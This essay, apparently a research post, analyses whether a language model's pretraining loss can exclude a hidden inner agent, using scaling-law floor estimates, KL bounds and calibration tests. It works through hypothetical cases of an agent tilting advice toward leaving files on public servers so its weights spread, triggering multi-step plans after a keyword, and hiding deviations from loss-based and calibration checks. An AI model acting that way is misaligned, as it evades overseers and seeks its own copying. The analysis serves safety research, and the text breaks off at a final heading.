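| Pretrained model | Loss (nats per token) | Reducible loss at the best-fitting floor | Reducible loss across the range of floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.61 |
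| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 1.65 | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.47 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 1.59 | 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 1.53 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 1.50 | 0.07 | 0 to 0.33 |

The lower ends of the ranges are the most certain figures in the table. Whatever the true entropy is, Qwen2.5-72B must have a reducible loss of at least about 0.28 nats per token on this text, because another model predicts the same passages that much better. There is no better model to compare with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, so its reducible loss could be as low as 0, which would mean that it predicts the passages as well as possible. A future model with a lower loss would rule that out.

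Even at the best-fitting floor, halving the reducible loss takes between nine and 38 times as many weights in most of the fitted families. The figures cover only models whose developers have released the weights, so they don't show how close the largest closed models are to the floor.

### How far to trust the floor

The range from 0.260 to 0.334 describes how well different floors fit the data if the assumed curve is right. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that it isn't a full statistical interval, and it leaves out several other ways the estimate could be wrong.

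The largest models in the fit had about 15 billion weights. The losses of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and other very large models set an upper limit on the floor but weren't used to fit the curve. Without that limit, the fit would have allowed floors up to 0.352, even though two models in the study already had a lower loss.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared a law in which the whole reducible loss follows a single power of model size with one in which it is the sum of two parts that shrink at different rates. The two laws predicted the losses of models left out of the fit about equally well. They give different forecasts for larger models, but nobody has trained the matching sets of large models needed to choose between them.

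A third problem is that the loss of very large models may fall more slowly than the fitted laws predict. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) cite evidence of this in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* They suggest that only one component of the loss follows a power law, and that this component depends on how highly the model ranks the correct token, not on the probability it gives that token. In their tests on 32 models, a power law fitted this component slightly better than the whole loss. On web text, the power law accounted for 90 per cent of the variation between models in this component, against 87 per cent for the whole loss.

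If the loss falls more slowly than expected because the true floor is higher than the fitted one, current models are closer to the best possible prediction than the table suggests. If the cause is instead that training becomes less effective at large sizes, the models may have more room to improve than the trend implies. The slowdown alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A scaling law also estimates only the loss that one way of building models approaches as it scales up. Arora and Goyal equate the Chinchilla floor with the entropy of language, but they assume that models learn the distribution of language perfectly as model size and training data grow without limit. If models of this kind always miss some pattern, the curve will level off above the entropy. The fitted floor will then be too high and the estimated reducible loss too small, even if the curve fits well.

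The floor also depends on the text. On C4, an older collection of web pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a best-fitting floor of 0.385 nats per byte, with a range of 0.320 to 0.417. This is about a fifth higher than on the recent pages. Researchers therefore can't measure one irreducible loss for English and apply it to every model.

This uncertainty greatly affects any estimate calculated from the floor. For example, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used their scaling laws to estimate how large two models must be for their averaged predictions to beat a single model of twice the size, when all are trained on the same text. For the Pythia family, the answer ranged from 2.9 trillion to 1.6 quadrillion weights per model, depending on the floor they assumed.

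### What the text can't show

Measuring the entropy directly would be better than extrapolating it, but that would require many continuations of the same context, and a passage of several hundred tokens almost never appears twice with different endings. If a story continues with "She poured the tea into the cup", we can't count how often other writers would have chosen "mug" at that point.

This is why Arora and Goyal argue that separating the two parts of the loss requires people who can judge how predictable the text is.

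The entropy of a model's predicted probabilities is not a reliable estimate of the entropy of the text. In a fully calibrated model, the average entropy of the predictions always equals the average loss, however poorly the model predicts. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, compared these two averages in four models and found that they closely matched in three of them when the model had read a lot of preceding text. This would happen if the models approximated the true distribution very well, but the researchers note that it could have other explanations.

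Another option is to treat a much better model's predictions as the truth. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-72B, measuring the KL divergence from its prediction to those of smaller Qwen models in each context. They then tested whether simpler signals could predict this divergence. A smaller model's own entropy explained only 10 per cent of the variation between contexts for the largest Qwen pair, and 12 to 27 per cent in three other model families. Disagreement between models of similar size explained more, at 54 per cent in Qwen and 27 to 35 per cent in the others. So a model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to where its loss could be reduced. The larger model is also imperfect, so this method can miss errors that the models share.

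### Longer contexts

A predictor that has read more of a document generally has more information, so the entropy of the next token depends on how much text came before it. Shannon thought the entropy per character stopped falling after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues tested this with three existing models, with between 1 and 8 billion weights, and a fourth that they trained themselves. They ran the models over tens of thousands of long documents from C4 and recorded the average loss at each distance from the start.

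The loss kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest tested, with no sign of levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models had almost identical losses. The loss on Wikipedia articles fell just as steadily, but the loss on poems was higher and seemed to level off. Although the decline was slow at long distances, it means that text thousands of characters back still helps to predict the next character.

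The researchers checked this without a language model by counting how often pairs of characters occurred together at a given distance. Characters in C4 were still slightly correlated when they were thousands of characters apart. So the falling loss reflects a property of the text and not only a quirk of the models, although such a correlation doesn't by itself show that one passage directly affects another.

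The estimated floor of 0.3173 applies to passages of at most 1,024 tokens, or about 4,800 characters, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored nothing longer. The entropy of text deeper into a long document is probably lower. The loss is lower too, so the gap between them could be larger or smaller than in the table.

Long contexts are also a likely source of the remaining reducible loss. Scheibner and colleagues found that as their own model trained, its loss at short distances quickly came close to its final value, while its loss at long distances improved much more slowly. A possible explanation, from Cagnetta and colleagues, is that the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and random variation in a finite training sample can hide a weak connection. This variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of training tokens, so a model needs much more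 text to learn to use slightly more distant words.

They tested this theory on small models trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. For both, they used only measurements of how the connections and the entropy changed with distance to predict how fast the loss would fall with more training text, and the predictions agreed well with experiment. The entropy measurements imply that each doubling of the context removes about 20 per cent of the entropy above its long-run level in the stories, and about 17 per cent in the Wikipedia articles. If the theory also holds for the largest models, part of their reducible loss comes from distant connections that even trillions of tokens don't reveal clearly enough.

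### Errors that every training run makes

Some of a model's errors come from chance in its training run. Developers start training from random weights and present the text in a random order, so two runs with the same design and data produce models that make somewhat different predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used these differences to divide the reducible loss into two parts. They averaged the log probabilities from several runs, rescaled them to add up to one, and measured how much lower the loss of the combined prediction was than the average loss of the individual models. This improvement reflects the disagreement between the runs, and the rest of the reducible loss comes from errors they share.

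In the Delphi family, for example, three models with 9.7 billion weights had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte, and combining them lowered the loss to 0.435. After adjusting for the small number of models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated that disagreement accounted for about 14 per cent of the reducible loss, and the other 86 per cent was common to all three. Across the families, the share due to disagreement ranged from 5 per cent in the smallest models to 15 per cent in a pair of models with 6.9 billion weights. These figures assume a floor of 0.3337. With the best-fitting floor of 0.3173, the share due to disagreement in the large Delphi models falls to about 13 per cent.

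Disagreement shrinks as models grow, but more slowly than the common error, so its share increases. Extrapolating to models with a trillion weights, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that share at 17 to 20 per cent for families of models that differ only in their random starting point and data order, or 10 to 25 per cent across the range of floors. They also found that much of the disagreement arises early in training. Two runs that shared the first half of training and then saw the remaining text in different orders had about 63 per cent less disagreement than fully separate runs.

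An inner agent could contribute to either part of the reducible loss. If it appeared by chance in one training run, its errors would be peculiar to that run and would add to the disagreement between runs. If this kind of training tended to produce the same inner agent every time, its errors would be among those that all the models share, so comparing runs would not reveal it. Most of the reducible loss comes from shared errors, but the ordinary limits of model size and training data would produce shared errors too, so their large share is not evidence of an inner agent.

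The small gains in the recalibration tests described earlier came from three kinds of adjustment. One rescaled all of a model's log probabilities by a single factor, one gave every token its own scale and offset, and one used a small neural network. All three used only the model's output, not the preceding text.

The largest gains were in small models. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best adjustment lowered the loss by only about 0.0004 nats per token, roughly 0.1 per cent of its estimated reducible loss. The Qwen models' confidence in their top choice differed from how often it was right by an average of 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. A more flexible adjustment might lower the loss further, but the tests suggest that the large models' remaining errors come almost entirely from failing to use information in the context.

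### Loss is very uneven across tokens

Loss varies widely between tokens, so an average of 1.5 nats per token doesn't describe a typical one. Scheibner and colleagues plotted the distribution of loss over tokens in C4 for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Many tokens had a loss close to zero, and the number at higher losses fell off roughly exponentially, with a long tail of tokens to which the model gave very low probability.

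As the model read more of a document, a growing fraction of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, while the uncertainty about the other tokens declined slowly. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty. The researchers saw no group of nearly certain tokens when the model had read only a little text, so the rules of spelling and grammar alone don't explain them. A plausible reason is that long documents repeat names, phrases and facts, although the researchers didn't test this.

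If half of all tokens had almost no loss, the other half would need an average loss of 3 nats for the overall average to be 1.5 nats. A token has a loss of 3 nats when the model gave it a probability of about 5 per cent. The real distribution is smoother, but the model is still almost certain of many of the tokens in a long document, and those are the tokens on which a shift of probability adds the most loss.

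The reducible loss is probably spread unevenly across tokens too. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens into six groups by difficulty, using the uncertainty of a separate model, and compared how much runs of the Pythia models disagreed on each group. As the models grew, disagreement shrank quickly on the easy tokens and slowly on the hard ones, so the hard tokens made up a growing share of the disagreement. But disagreement is only part of the reducible loss, and the errors common to all runs may follow a different pattern.

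The disagreement between models could also be several times larger on chess games, folk tunes in a text notation, chemical formulas and computer-checked mathematical proofs than on web pages. The estimates of the floor don't cover such specialised text, so a model with a small reducible loss on ordinary prose may still be far from the best possible prediction on a proof or a chess game.

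## How much deviation fits into a given amount of loss?

The same average loss can come from small errors on every token or large errors on a few. A deviation that adds ℓ nats at a fraction f of tokens raises the average loss by f × ℓ, so adding 0.07 nats at every token raises it as much as adding 7 nats at one token in a hundred. The best open model's reducible loss on web text is estimated at 0.07 nats per token, though the true value could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.33. Ordinary approximation error probably accounts for nearly all of this loss, but the estimate gives a scale for judging how much loss a deviation adds.

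### Rare, large deviations

Suppose an inner agent wants a particular token at a point where the text gives no reason for it. It can move almost all the probability onto that token by dividing the probability of every other token by the same factor. If the factor is 22,000, the sampler picks the agent's token about 99.995 per cent of the time. If the training text continues with a different token, the loss rises by ln 22,000, or about 10 nats. Most of that increase comes from making the token nearly certain. A 99 per cent chance of getting the token adds 4.6 nats, and a 50 per cent chance adds only 0.69.

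The table shows how much a ten-nat deviation adds to the average loss at four frequencies. The last column gives the number of deviations in a trillion tokens of similar text written by the model.

| How often it happens | Loss added (nats per token) | Share of a reducible loss of 0.07 | Deviations in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1/7 | 1 billion |
| 1 token in a million | 0.00001 | 1/7,000 | 1 million |
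| 1 token in a billion | 0.00000001 | 1/7 million | 1,000 |
| 1 token in a trillion | 0.00000000001 | 1/7 billion | 1 |

A reducible loss of 0.07 nats would allow a ten-nat deviation at one token in every 143 if the model predicted perfectly everywhere else. Nobody thinks current models predict that well, but even a thousandth of the reducible loss would allow one such deviation in every 143,000 tokens, or about one in every 143 documents of 1,000 tokens.

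The uncertainty about the 0.07 figure matters little in the lower rows. If the reducible loss were ten times smaller, a deviation at one token in a billion would still account for only one part in 700,000 of it.

In the thread under *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a commenter compared two much lower rates of inputs that happen to make a network misfire. If one input in a billion does so, the model will occasionally meet one and "go wild". If the rate is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, it never will. If each misfire adds ten nats of loss, the average loss rises by about 10⁻⁸ nats in the first case and 10⁻⁴⁹⁹ nats in the second. A model that will eventually misbehave and one that never will can therefore differ in average loss by only a hundred-millionth of a nat.

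### Small, frequent deviations

An inner agent could instead influence many documents slightly. Suppose 10 per cent of articles about storing large files advise readers to leave the files on a public server. An agent that wants the network's weights copied onto more machines might raise the probability of that advice to 50 per cent. In the 90 per cent that give other advice, the loss rises by ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats. In the other 10 per cent, it falls by ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The average increase per article is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats.

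The total increase in loss is 0.37 nats even if the advice takes up a whole sentence, as long as the model changes only how often it gives the advice and writes each version as people would. One such change in every 1,000-token document raises the average loss by about 0.0004 nats per token, which is about 1/190 of a reducible loss of 0.07 nats per token.

The tilt changes the advice in 40 of every 100 documents, so it adds about 0.9 nats for each document it changes. A deviation that forces one token with near-certainty adds ten nats for each document it changes.

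The loss from a small shift in probability grows with the square of the shift, so for the same total loss the agent can change more outcomes by tilting many decisions slightly than by tilting one strongly. If it spreads the 0.37 nats over a hundred decisions, it can raise each probability from 10 per cent to about 12.8 per cent, which changes 2.8 outcomes on average. Tilting a single decision to 50 per cent changes 0.4 on average. For a fixed total loss, the number of changed outcomes grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions.

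Pinsker's inequality implies that if a deviation adds K nats per document to the loss of a perfect predictor, it can't change the probability of any outcome by more than √(K/2). For K = 0.01, the limit is about 7 percentage points. This limit applies to each outcome separately, so a model that writes millions of documents could still change many outcomes in total.

### Why rare deviations cause more concern

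Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that, when a system learns by imitating a demonstrator, we should worry much less if an event's probability rises from 1 to 2 per cent than if it rises from one in a billion to 1 per cent. They observe that in a world largely governed by humans, people keep most truly devastating events below a 1 per cent chance. An event that people almost never cause may be one they have very good reason to avoid.

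The log loss hardly reflects this difference. Raising a probability from 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.003 nats to the loss, and raising it from one in a billion to 1 per cent adds 0.010 nats, only about three times as much.

Researchers also focus on rare deviations because a single output might do great harm. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* is about estimating the probability of model behaviours too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. One example is proposing an action that triggers a "catastrophe detector", a test that flags actions that would cause large-scale harm. If even one such action is unacceptable, a rate of one in a billion is still a problem for a system that proposes billions of actions.

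Many harmful plans need more than one output, and the loss from changing the probabilities at every step adds up. Suppose a plan needs twenty particular choices in one document, and people make each of them 10 per cent of the time. All twenty would occur by chance in one document in 10²⁰. An agent that raised the probability of each choice to 50 per cent would complete the plan in about one document in a million, and would add an average of 20 × 0.37, or 7.4 nats, to the loss on every document where the choices come up.

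The agent could complete the plan just as often while adding far less loss. It could leave the predictions unchanged until the first six choices happened to match the plan, which occurs in one document in a million, and then make the other fourteen almost certain. This adds about 10 nats in such a document, because the model can return to ordinary prediction as soon as the text departs from the plan. The average added loss is 0.00001 nats per document, about 700,000 times less than with the tilts.

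For a plan of this kind, a rare departure is much harder to exclude than a constant bias. The opposite holds for goals that advance a little with each reader or each program. An agent that wanted many people to hold a certain opinion, or a certain weakness to be common in software, would gain from slight biases in a huge number of decisions, and no single output would need to look unusual. *No, really, it predicts next tokens* dismisses small deviations, which is reasonable for a takeover that depends on a long series of unlikely steps, but this reasoning doesn't cover gradual influence.

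### What a low loss can guarantee

These examples show how little a deviation can add to the loss. We can also work in the other direction and find, in two steps, how often a model with a given loss could do something that people never do.

Let P be the distribution of documents that people write, and let Q be the distribution of documents that the model would generate, one token at a time. Each distribution gives a document a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

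KL(P||Q) = KL₁ + KL₂ + KL₃ + …

where KLₜ is the average KL divergence at the t-th token, given text that people wrote up to that point. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. It means that a document's KL divergence is the total of the reducible losses on its tokens. At 0.07 nats per token, a document of 1,000 tokens has a KL divergence of 70 nats.

Now choose an event, such as the document containing a certain instruction, and replace every document with a plain "yes" or "no" according to whether the event occurs. Throwing away detail can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so it can't increase the KL divergence between them. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. If the event occurs in a fraction a of people's documents and a fraction b of the model's, then

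KL(P||Q) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) uses the same inequality for false or otherwise invalid outputs that occur in a model's training text. It shows that a model with a finite KL divergence from the text can't stop producing them altogether. For an inner agent, the more interesting case is an event that people never produce. Setting a to zero gives

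KL(P||Q) ≥ ln[1/(1 − b)]

The formula holds because a model that gives a total probability of b to documents people never write has only 1 − b left for the documents they do write. Its loss is lowest when it multiplies the correct probability of every human document by 1 − b, which adds −ln(1 − b) to the loss on each. A model that does this reaches the bound exactly, so the loss alone cannot give a stricter limit on b.

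Rearranging the formula gives the largest b that a given loss allows, which is 1 − e^(−K) for a KL divergence of K nats per document. A reducible loss of 0.07 nats per token gives K = 70 for a 1,000-token document, so b can be as large as 1 minus about 4 × 10⁻³¹. As far as the arithmetic goes, almost every document the model writes could therefore contain the event. The next table shows how small the reducible loss would have to be to give a useful guarantee for documents of this length.

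| To guarantee that the event occurs in fewer than | Reducible loss must be below (nats per token) | How many times smaller than 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| half of documents | 0.0007 | 100 |
| 1 document in 100 | 0.00001 | 7,000 |
| 1 document in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 70,000 |
| 1 document in a million | 0.000000001 | 70 million |

These figures barely change if the event appears very rarely in human text. If people produced it in one document in a million and the model produced it in one in 1,000, the KL divergence would be at least 0.00099 nats per document, compared with 0.00100 if people never produced it.

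In the bound, an event that occurs in a small fraction b of documents adds about b nats per document, or one nat per occurrence. The ten-nat deviations add ten times as much because they are concentrated in a few documents. For example, a model that gives the event a 0.1 per cent chance in every document adds 0.001 nats per document, while one that makes it almost certain in one document in 1,000 produces it equally often but adds about 0.01. An agent that waits for good opportunities therefore adds more loss than one that acts at random, unless those opportunities never arise in the training text.

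A current model's average loss therefore can't rule out a deviation, even one that would be obvious to anyone who read the model's output. This isn't evidence that any model deviates. The bound gives the minimum loss that a deviation must add, and a model that never deviates can have the same loss.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask how many of the models with a given loss would be dangerous, which the loss alone does not determine. They study a proposed system called Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that statements about the world are true. They sort the possible predictors into "loss bands" by how far each is from the ideal prediction. They argue that dangerous predictors are a tiny minority within every band, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many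 questions. Random errors would almost never be coordinated in this way, and training would not directly reward such coordination. From this and some assumptions about how training proceeds, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

Bengio and colleagues' argument doesn't cover harm that could come about by chance or from honest mistakes. It also depends on conditions that ordinary pretraining doesn't meet. Their system would receive most of its text labelled as claims that someone made, so that it treats an expressed goal as evidence to explain. A language model that learns to continue raw text has no such labels, and they warn that it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation by imitation. Their distinction is still useful here because the bound counts every conceivable model with a given loss, including ones that no training run would produce.

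### Why adding text costs less than omitting it

The bound is so weak partly because of the direction of the KL divergence. KL(p||q) averages over the text that people write, so the loss is very high whenever they write something to which the model gives almost no probability. But when the model gives probability to something people never write, the loss rises only because the model has less probability left for everything else.

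If a certain kind of passage appears in 1 per cent of human documents but in only one in a million of the model's, the mismatch adds at least 0.082 nats per document to the loss. If the two figures are swapped, the minimum is 0.010 nats, about eight times less. The loss is infinite if the model gives no probability to something people write, but the minimum increase is still only 0.010 nats if the model puts something people never write in 1 per cent of its documents.

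*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper about why models make false statements, describes how any language model could be changed to write only the word "yay" 99 per cent of the time and otherwise write what it would have written before. The change lowers the probability of each ordinary document by a factor of at most 100, so the loss rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats per document. All of the increase comes from the first token, because a document that starts with any token other than "yay" must be an ordinary one, and the model predicts the rest of it as well as it did before.

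Spread over 1,000 tokens, the increase is 0.0046 nats per token. That is about a fifteenth of a reducible loss of 0.07, and far less than the gap of 0.03 nats per token between the two best open models on recent web pages. So a model that writes nonsense 99 per cent of the time can have a lower loss than a sensible one, and the same is true if it writes something harmful instead of "yay".

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives the equivalent example for image models, taken from van den Oord and Dambre. A model that produces random noise 99 per cent of the time and good pictures otherwise also has a loss at most 4.6 nats per image higher than a model that always produces the good pictures. The losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats, even for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The penalty for the noise is fixed, but the total loss grows with the size of the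 image or the length of the document.

The reversed divergence, KL(q||p), would be much stricter. It averages over what the model writes, so it becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to something that people never write. Cohen and his co-authors prove a limit on a divergence in this direction for their idealised imitation learner. They explain that there may be events that only the demonstrator would cause, "but no events that only the imitator would".

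Pretraining can't simply switch to that direction. Calculating KL(q||p) requires the probability that people would write each passage the model generates, and the training text contains only passages that people did write. Counting every other passage as impossible would not work either, because the model could then never write a new sentence. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* points out that the model would have to give zero probability to every string missing from its finite training text, which is usually not what anyone wants.

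### Prompts unlike the training text

The bound holds when the model writes whole documents from scratch or continues passages drawn at random from text like its training text. In both cases, the bound also covers whatever the model writes after first departing from human text. The pretraining loss never includes that later text, but b is the probability of the event over the whole document, however the event comes about.

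In practice, users and developers choose the prompts, and they may choose kinds that are rare in the training text. Suppose a kind of prompt begins only one training document in a million. The model's reducible loss on those documents could be a million times higher than its average over all documents. To guarantee that the event follows fewer than one in 1,000 of these prompts, the average reducible loss would have to be below about 10⁻¹² nats per token, rather than 10⁻⁶.

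A model could do much worse on its worst prompt than it does on average. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". If everyone gave a model its worst prompt, it would make false statements at a very high rate, however good its average loss. An inner agent that acts only in one unusual situation would be similar, except that its errors would serve a goal.

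A deployed model also creates some unusual prompts for itself, because it continues from its own earlier output, and this can make errors accumulate. Cohen and colleagues describe a result from imitation learning, by Ross and Bagnell, for an imitator that makes errors at a rate ε in situations the demonstrator would reach. When the imitator acts alone for T steps, the limit on its errors rises to T²ε, because one mistake can take it into situations where it has never seen the demonstrator act. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a million per step, that limit is one error, so the result no longer guarantees that errors will be rare.

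The keyword example is an extreme case of this, because once the keyword appears, the model is continuing a document unlike any that people have written.

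## Could anyone see a deviation in the loss figures?

A ten-nat deviation at one token in a million raises a model's average loss by 0.00001 nats per token. Even a tester who knew exactly what the loss should be without the deviation would have to score about 560 billion tokens to detect the increase. Comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that lacked the deviation would take only a few million tokens, but such a model is almost never available.

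### How many tokens an average needs

Loss varies so much between tokens that the average over any sample of text differs slightly from the true average. The standard deviation, σ, measures this variation and is roughly the typical distance of a single token's loss from the average. For log loss, 2.5 nats is a reasonable round figure. If half of all tokens have no loss and the losses of the rest are exponentially distributed with an average of 3 nats, which is close to the pattern Scheibner and colleagues found, the standard deviation is 2.6 nats.

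When a tester averages n tokens, the high and low values partly cancel, and the average typically misses the true value by σ/√n. To see an increase of δ, the tester needs δ to be z times larger than this error, where z is the tester's choice. Setting δ = zσ/√n and rearranging gives

n ≈ (zσ/δ)²

A common choice is z = 3, because chance alone produces an upward error that large only about once in 740 samples. For δ = 0.00001, n is (3 × 2.5/0.00001)², or about 5.6 × 10¹¹ tokens. That is about two fifths as much text as DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, and the model being tested must not have trained on any of it. Even with that much text, the test would miss the increase about half the time. The number of tokens needed is probably higher still, since tokens from the same document tend to be easy or hard to predict together.

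### Comparing two models token by token

Most of the variation in loss comes from the text. An unusual surname, for example, produces a large loss in almost any model. A tester with two models can score both on the same tokens and subtract one loss from the other, which removes the variation they share. The formula still applies, but σ is now the standard deviation of the difference, which can be far smaller than 2.5 nats.

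If the second model differs only in lacking the deviation, the two models' losses are equal at every unaffected token. For a ten-nat deviation at one token in a million, the differences average 0.00001 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The formula gives 9 million tokens, in which the deviation occurs about nine times. The tester needs fewer, because a single ten-nat gap between two supposedly identical models is conclusive, and a sample of 3 million tokens has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one.

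A small, frequent deviation takes longer to show up in the losses. When the prediction of a fair coin moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the difference in loss averages 0.0002 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The tester therefore needs (3 × 0.02/0.0002)², or 90,000, affected tokens to show that 0.51 is the worse prediction. Comparing the two models' probabilities instead would reveal the difference at the first affected token.

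| Deviation | Loss added (nats per token) | Tokens needed using the average alone | Tokens needed with an identical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten nats at 1 token in 1,000 | 0.01 | 560,000 | 9,000 |
| Ten nats at 1 token in a million | 0.00001 | 560 billion | 9 million |
| Ten nats at 1 token in a billion | 0.00000001 | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ | 9 billion |
| 0.50 to 0.51 at 1 token in 1,000 | 0.0000002 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 90 million |

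If a deviation becomes ten times rarer, a tester who has only the average loss needs a hundred times as much text to detect it, while a tester who has the identical model needs ten times as much. For small shifts away from a perfect prediction, the tenfold figure follows from the earlier result that the added loss δ is half the average squared relative change in the probabilities. The standard deviation of the difference in loss is then √(2δ), so the formula for the amount of text needed becomes n ≈ 2z²/δ.

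### Why no identical model is available

To make a copy of the model that lacked only the deviation, a tester would first have to find the deviation, and after finding it would not need the comparison. The tester therefore has to compare the model with one that also differs in other ways.

The closest substitute is a second model trained with the same recipe, but the predictions of two such models already differ. The disagreement that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured in the large Delphi models implies that two runs' losses on the same token typically differ by about half a nat. With σ at 0.5, the tester would still need about 22 billion tokens to detect a difference of 0.00001. Detecting it wouldn't show that either model contains a hidden agent, because the average losses of two runs without one almost certainly differ by more.

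Comparing the model with an earlier saved copy has a similar problem, because everything else the model learned in the meantime also changed its loss. A forecast from a scaling law is much less precise. The two published fits of the Chinchilla law differ by about 0.03 nats per token on the same model, which is 3,000 times the increase the tester is looking for. Researchers have also found that conditional behaviour planted in a model doesn't show in its average loss.

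A tester could ignore the average and read the tokens with the highest loss. In the rough distribution used above, however, about 18,000 tokens in every million have a loss of ten nats or more. Real text may have fewer, but a single deviation would still be hidden among names, numbers, typing errors and abrupt changes of subject. A more promising search would cover only the tokens where the model was nearly certain of a different one. When a well-calibrated model gives a token a probability of 0.99995, it should be wrong about once in 20,000 such predictions. More mistakes than that would be suspicious, although slight overconfidence would also produce them.

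### Calibration as a test

This last idea is a calibration test, which compares the model's probabilities with what happens in the text and so needs no second model. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly how calibration relates to loss for predictions of yes-or-no events, such as whether the next token is "cup".

Błasiok and colleagues prove much the same result for such events that Nakkiran and colleagues give for whole answers. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule that changes its probabilities without using the text can lower its average loss.

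No real model is perfectly calibrated, so the researchers also prove an approximate version. It allows only gentle rules, which can't treat nearly equal probabilities very differently. Let G be the largest reduction in average log loss that any gentle rule achieves, and let C be the calibration error, which measures how far outcomes differ from predictions when the tester gives similar predictions similar weight. Then

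2C² ≤ G ≤ 4C

For example, if the best gentle rule lowers the loss by only 0.0002 nats, C can be at most 0.01, or about one percentage point. Conversely, if the calibration error is 0.01, no gentle rule can lower the loss by more than 0.04 nats.

Training to reduce the loss doesn't always produce a calibrated model. Błasiok and colleagues show that logistic regression, a simple statistical method, can be badly calibrated even at the lowest loss it can reach, because it can't represent the rule that would correct its predictions. They suggest that large neural networks usually can represent such a rule, since a few extra layers would be enough, and that training on huge datasets leaves few easy improvements of this kind. Their explanation is informal, but the recalibration results described earlier are consistent with it.

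A calibration test can detect some deviations with less data than a loss comparison. Suppose an inner agent raises the model's probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.51 on every toss. The tester needs (3 × 0.5/0.01)², or 22,500, tosses to distinguish a frequency of 50 per cent from one of 51. The loss comparison needed four times as many, because the calibration test checks whether 0.51 is correct, not whether it is worse than 0.50.

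The test is much weaker if the deviation occurs only in certain contexts. Suppose the agent raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 in one of every 1,000 contexts where the model outputs 0.60, and the other 999 predictions are right. The token then appears 59.99 per cent of the time in that group, and the tester needs about 216 million predictions of 0.60 to detect the difference. A tester who checked every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would get about 135 false alarms at z = 3, and so would need a stricter threshold and more text.

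### How a calibrated model can still deviate

A model can pass the calibration test perfectly even when its deviation adds a lot of loss. Suppose 10 per cent of articles for home users and 50 per cent of articles for software developers recommend storing files on a public server, and the two kinds of article are equally common. A model that gives the recommendation a probability of 30 per cent in both is perfectly calibrated, since 30 per cent of all the articles contain it. But the model recommends a public server to home users three times as often as people do. Its average loss is about 0.10 nats per article higher than if it gave the recommendation a probability of 10 per cent for home users and 50 per cent for developers.

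A rule that uses only the number 0.30 cannot correct this, because the prediction should be higher for developers and lower for home users. Calibration therefore does not limit the loss from ignoring information in the text.

To expose the deviation, the tester would have to think of dividing the articles by reader and check each group separately. An agent that responded to a less obvious feature could be well calibrated on every group the tester tried. Finding the deviation also wouldn't show why the model was wrong, since a model with no hidden agent that had never learned to tell home users from developers would make the same predictions.

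### Comparing a model's text with its loss

Pretraining loss and ordinary calibration tests use human-written text, but a deviation also affects what the model writes. One test covers both kinds of text. It checks for the mismatch mentioned earlier between a model's entropy over its own generations and its log loss on human text.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* applied this test to 19 pretrained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with between about 0.4 and 72 billion weights. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 Reddit stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems. It received the first 128 tokens of each human-written text and wrote at most 1,024 more.

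The models' entropy was well above their log loss, and the gap widened as the text grew longer. On human text, the loss at each position stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. The researchers attribute the gap to errors that accumulate when a model continues from its own output.

On prose, the gap shrank roughly as the model's size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger had a gap only about 11 per cent smaller. On code, the power was about −0.3, and a tenfold increase in size roughly halved the gap. The researchers attribute the difference to prose having a longer tail of rare words and ideas. However much text a model trains on, it will have seen some of these only once, and it may go wrong after producing one.

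Ordinary models already fail the test, so it cannot single out an inner agent. A rare deviation would also barely affect the result. If the agent makes one token in a million nearly certain, the entropy at that token falls from perhaps 1.5 nats to almost zero, which lowers the average by about 0.0000015 nats.

Developers commonly prevent the sampler from choosing very improbable tokens to reduce the accumulation of errors. This would block a keyword that had a one-in-a-trillion chance at every token, but not a keyword that the agent made almost certain when it found an opportunity.

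### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

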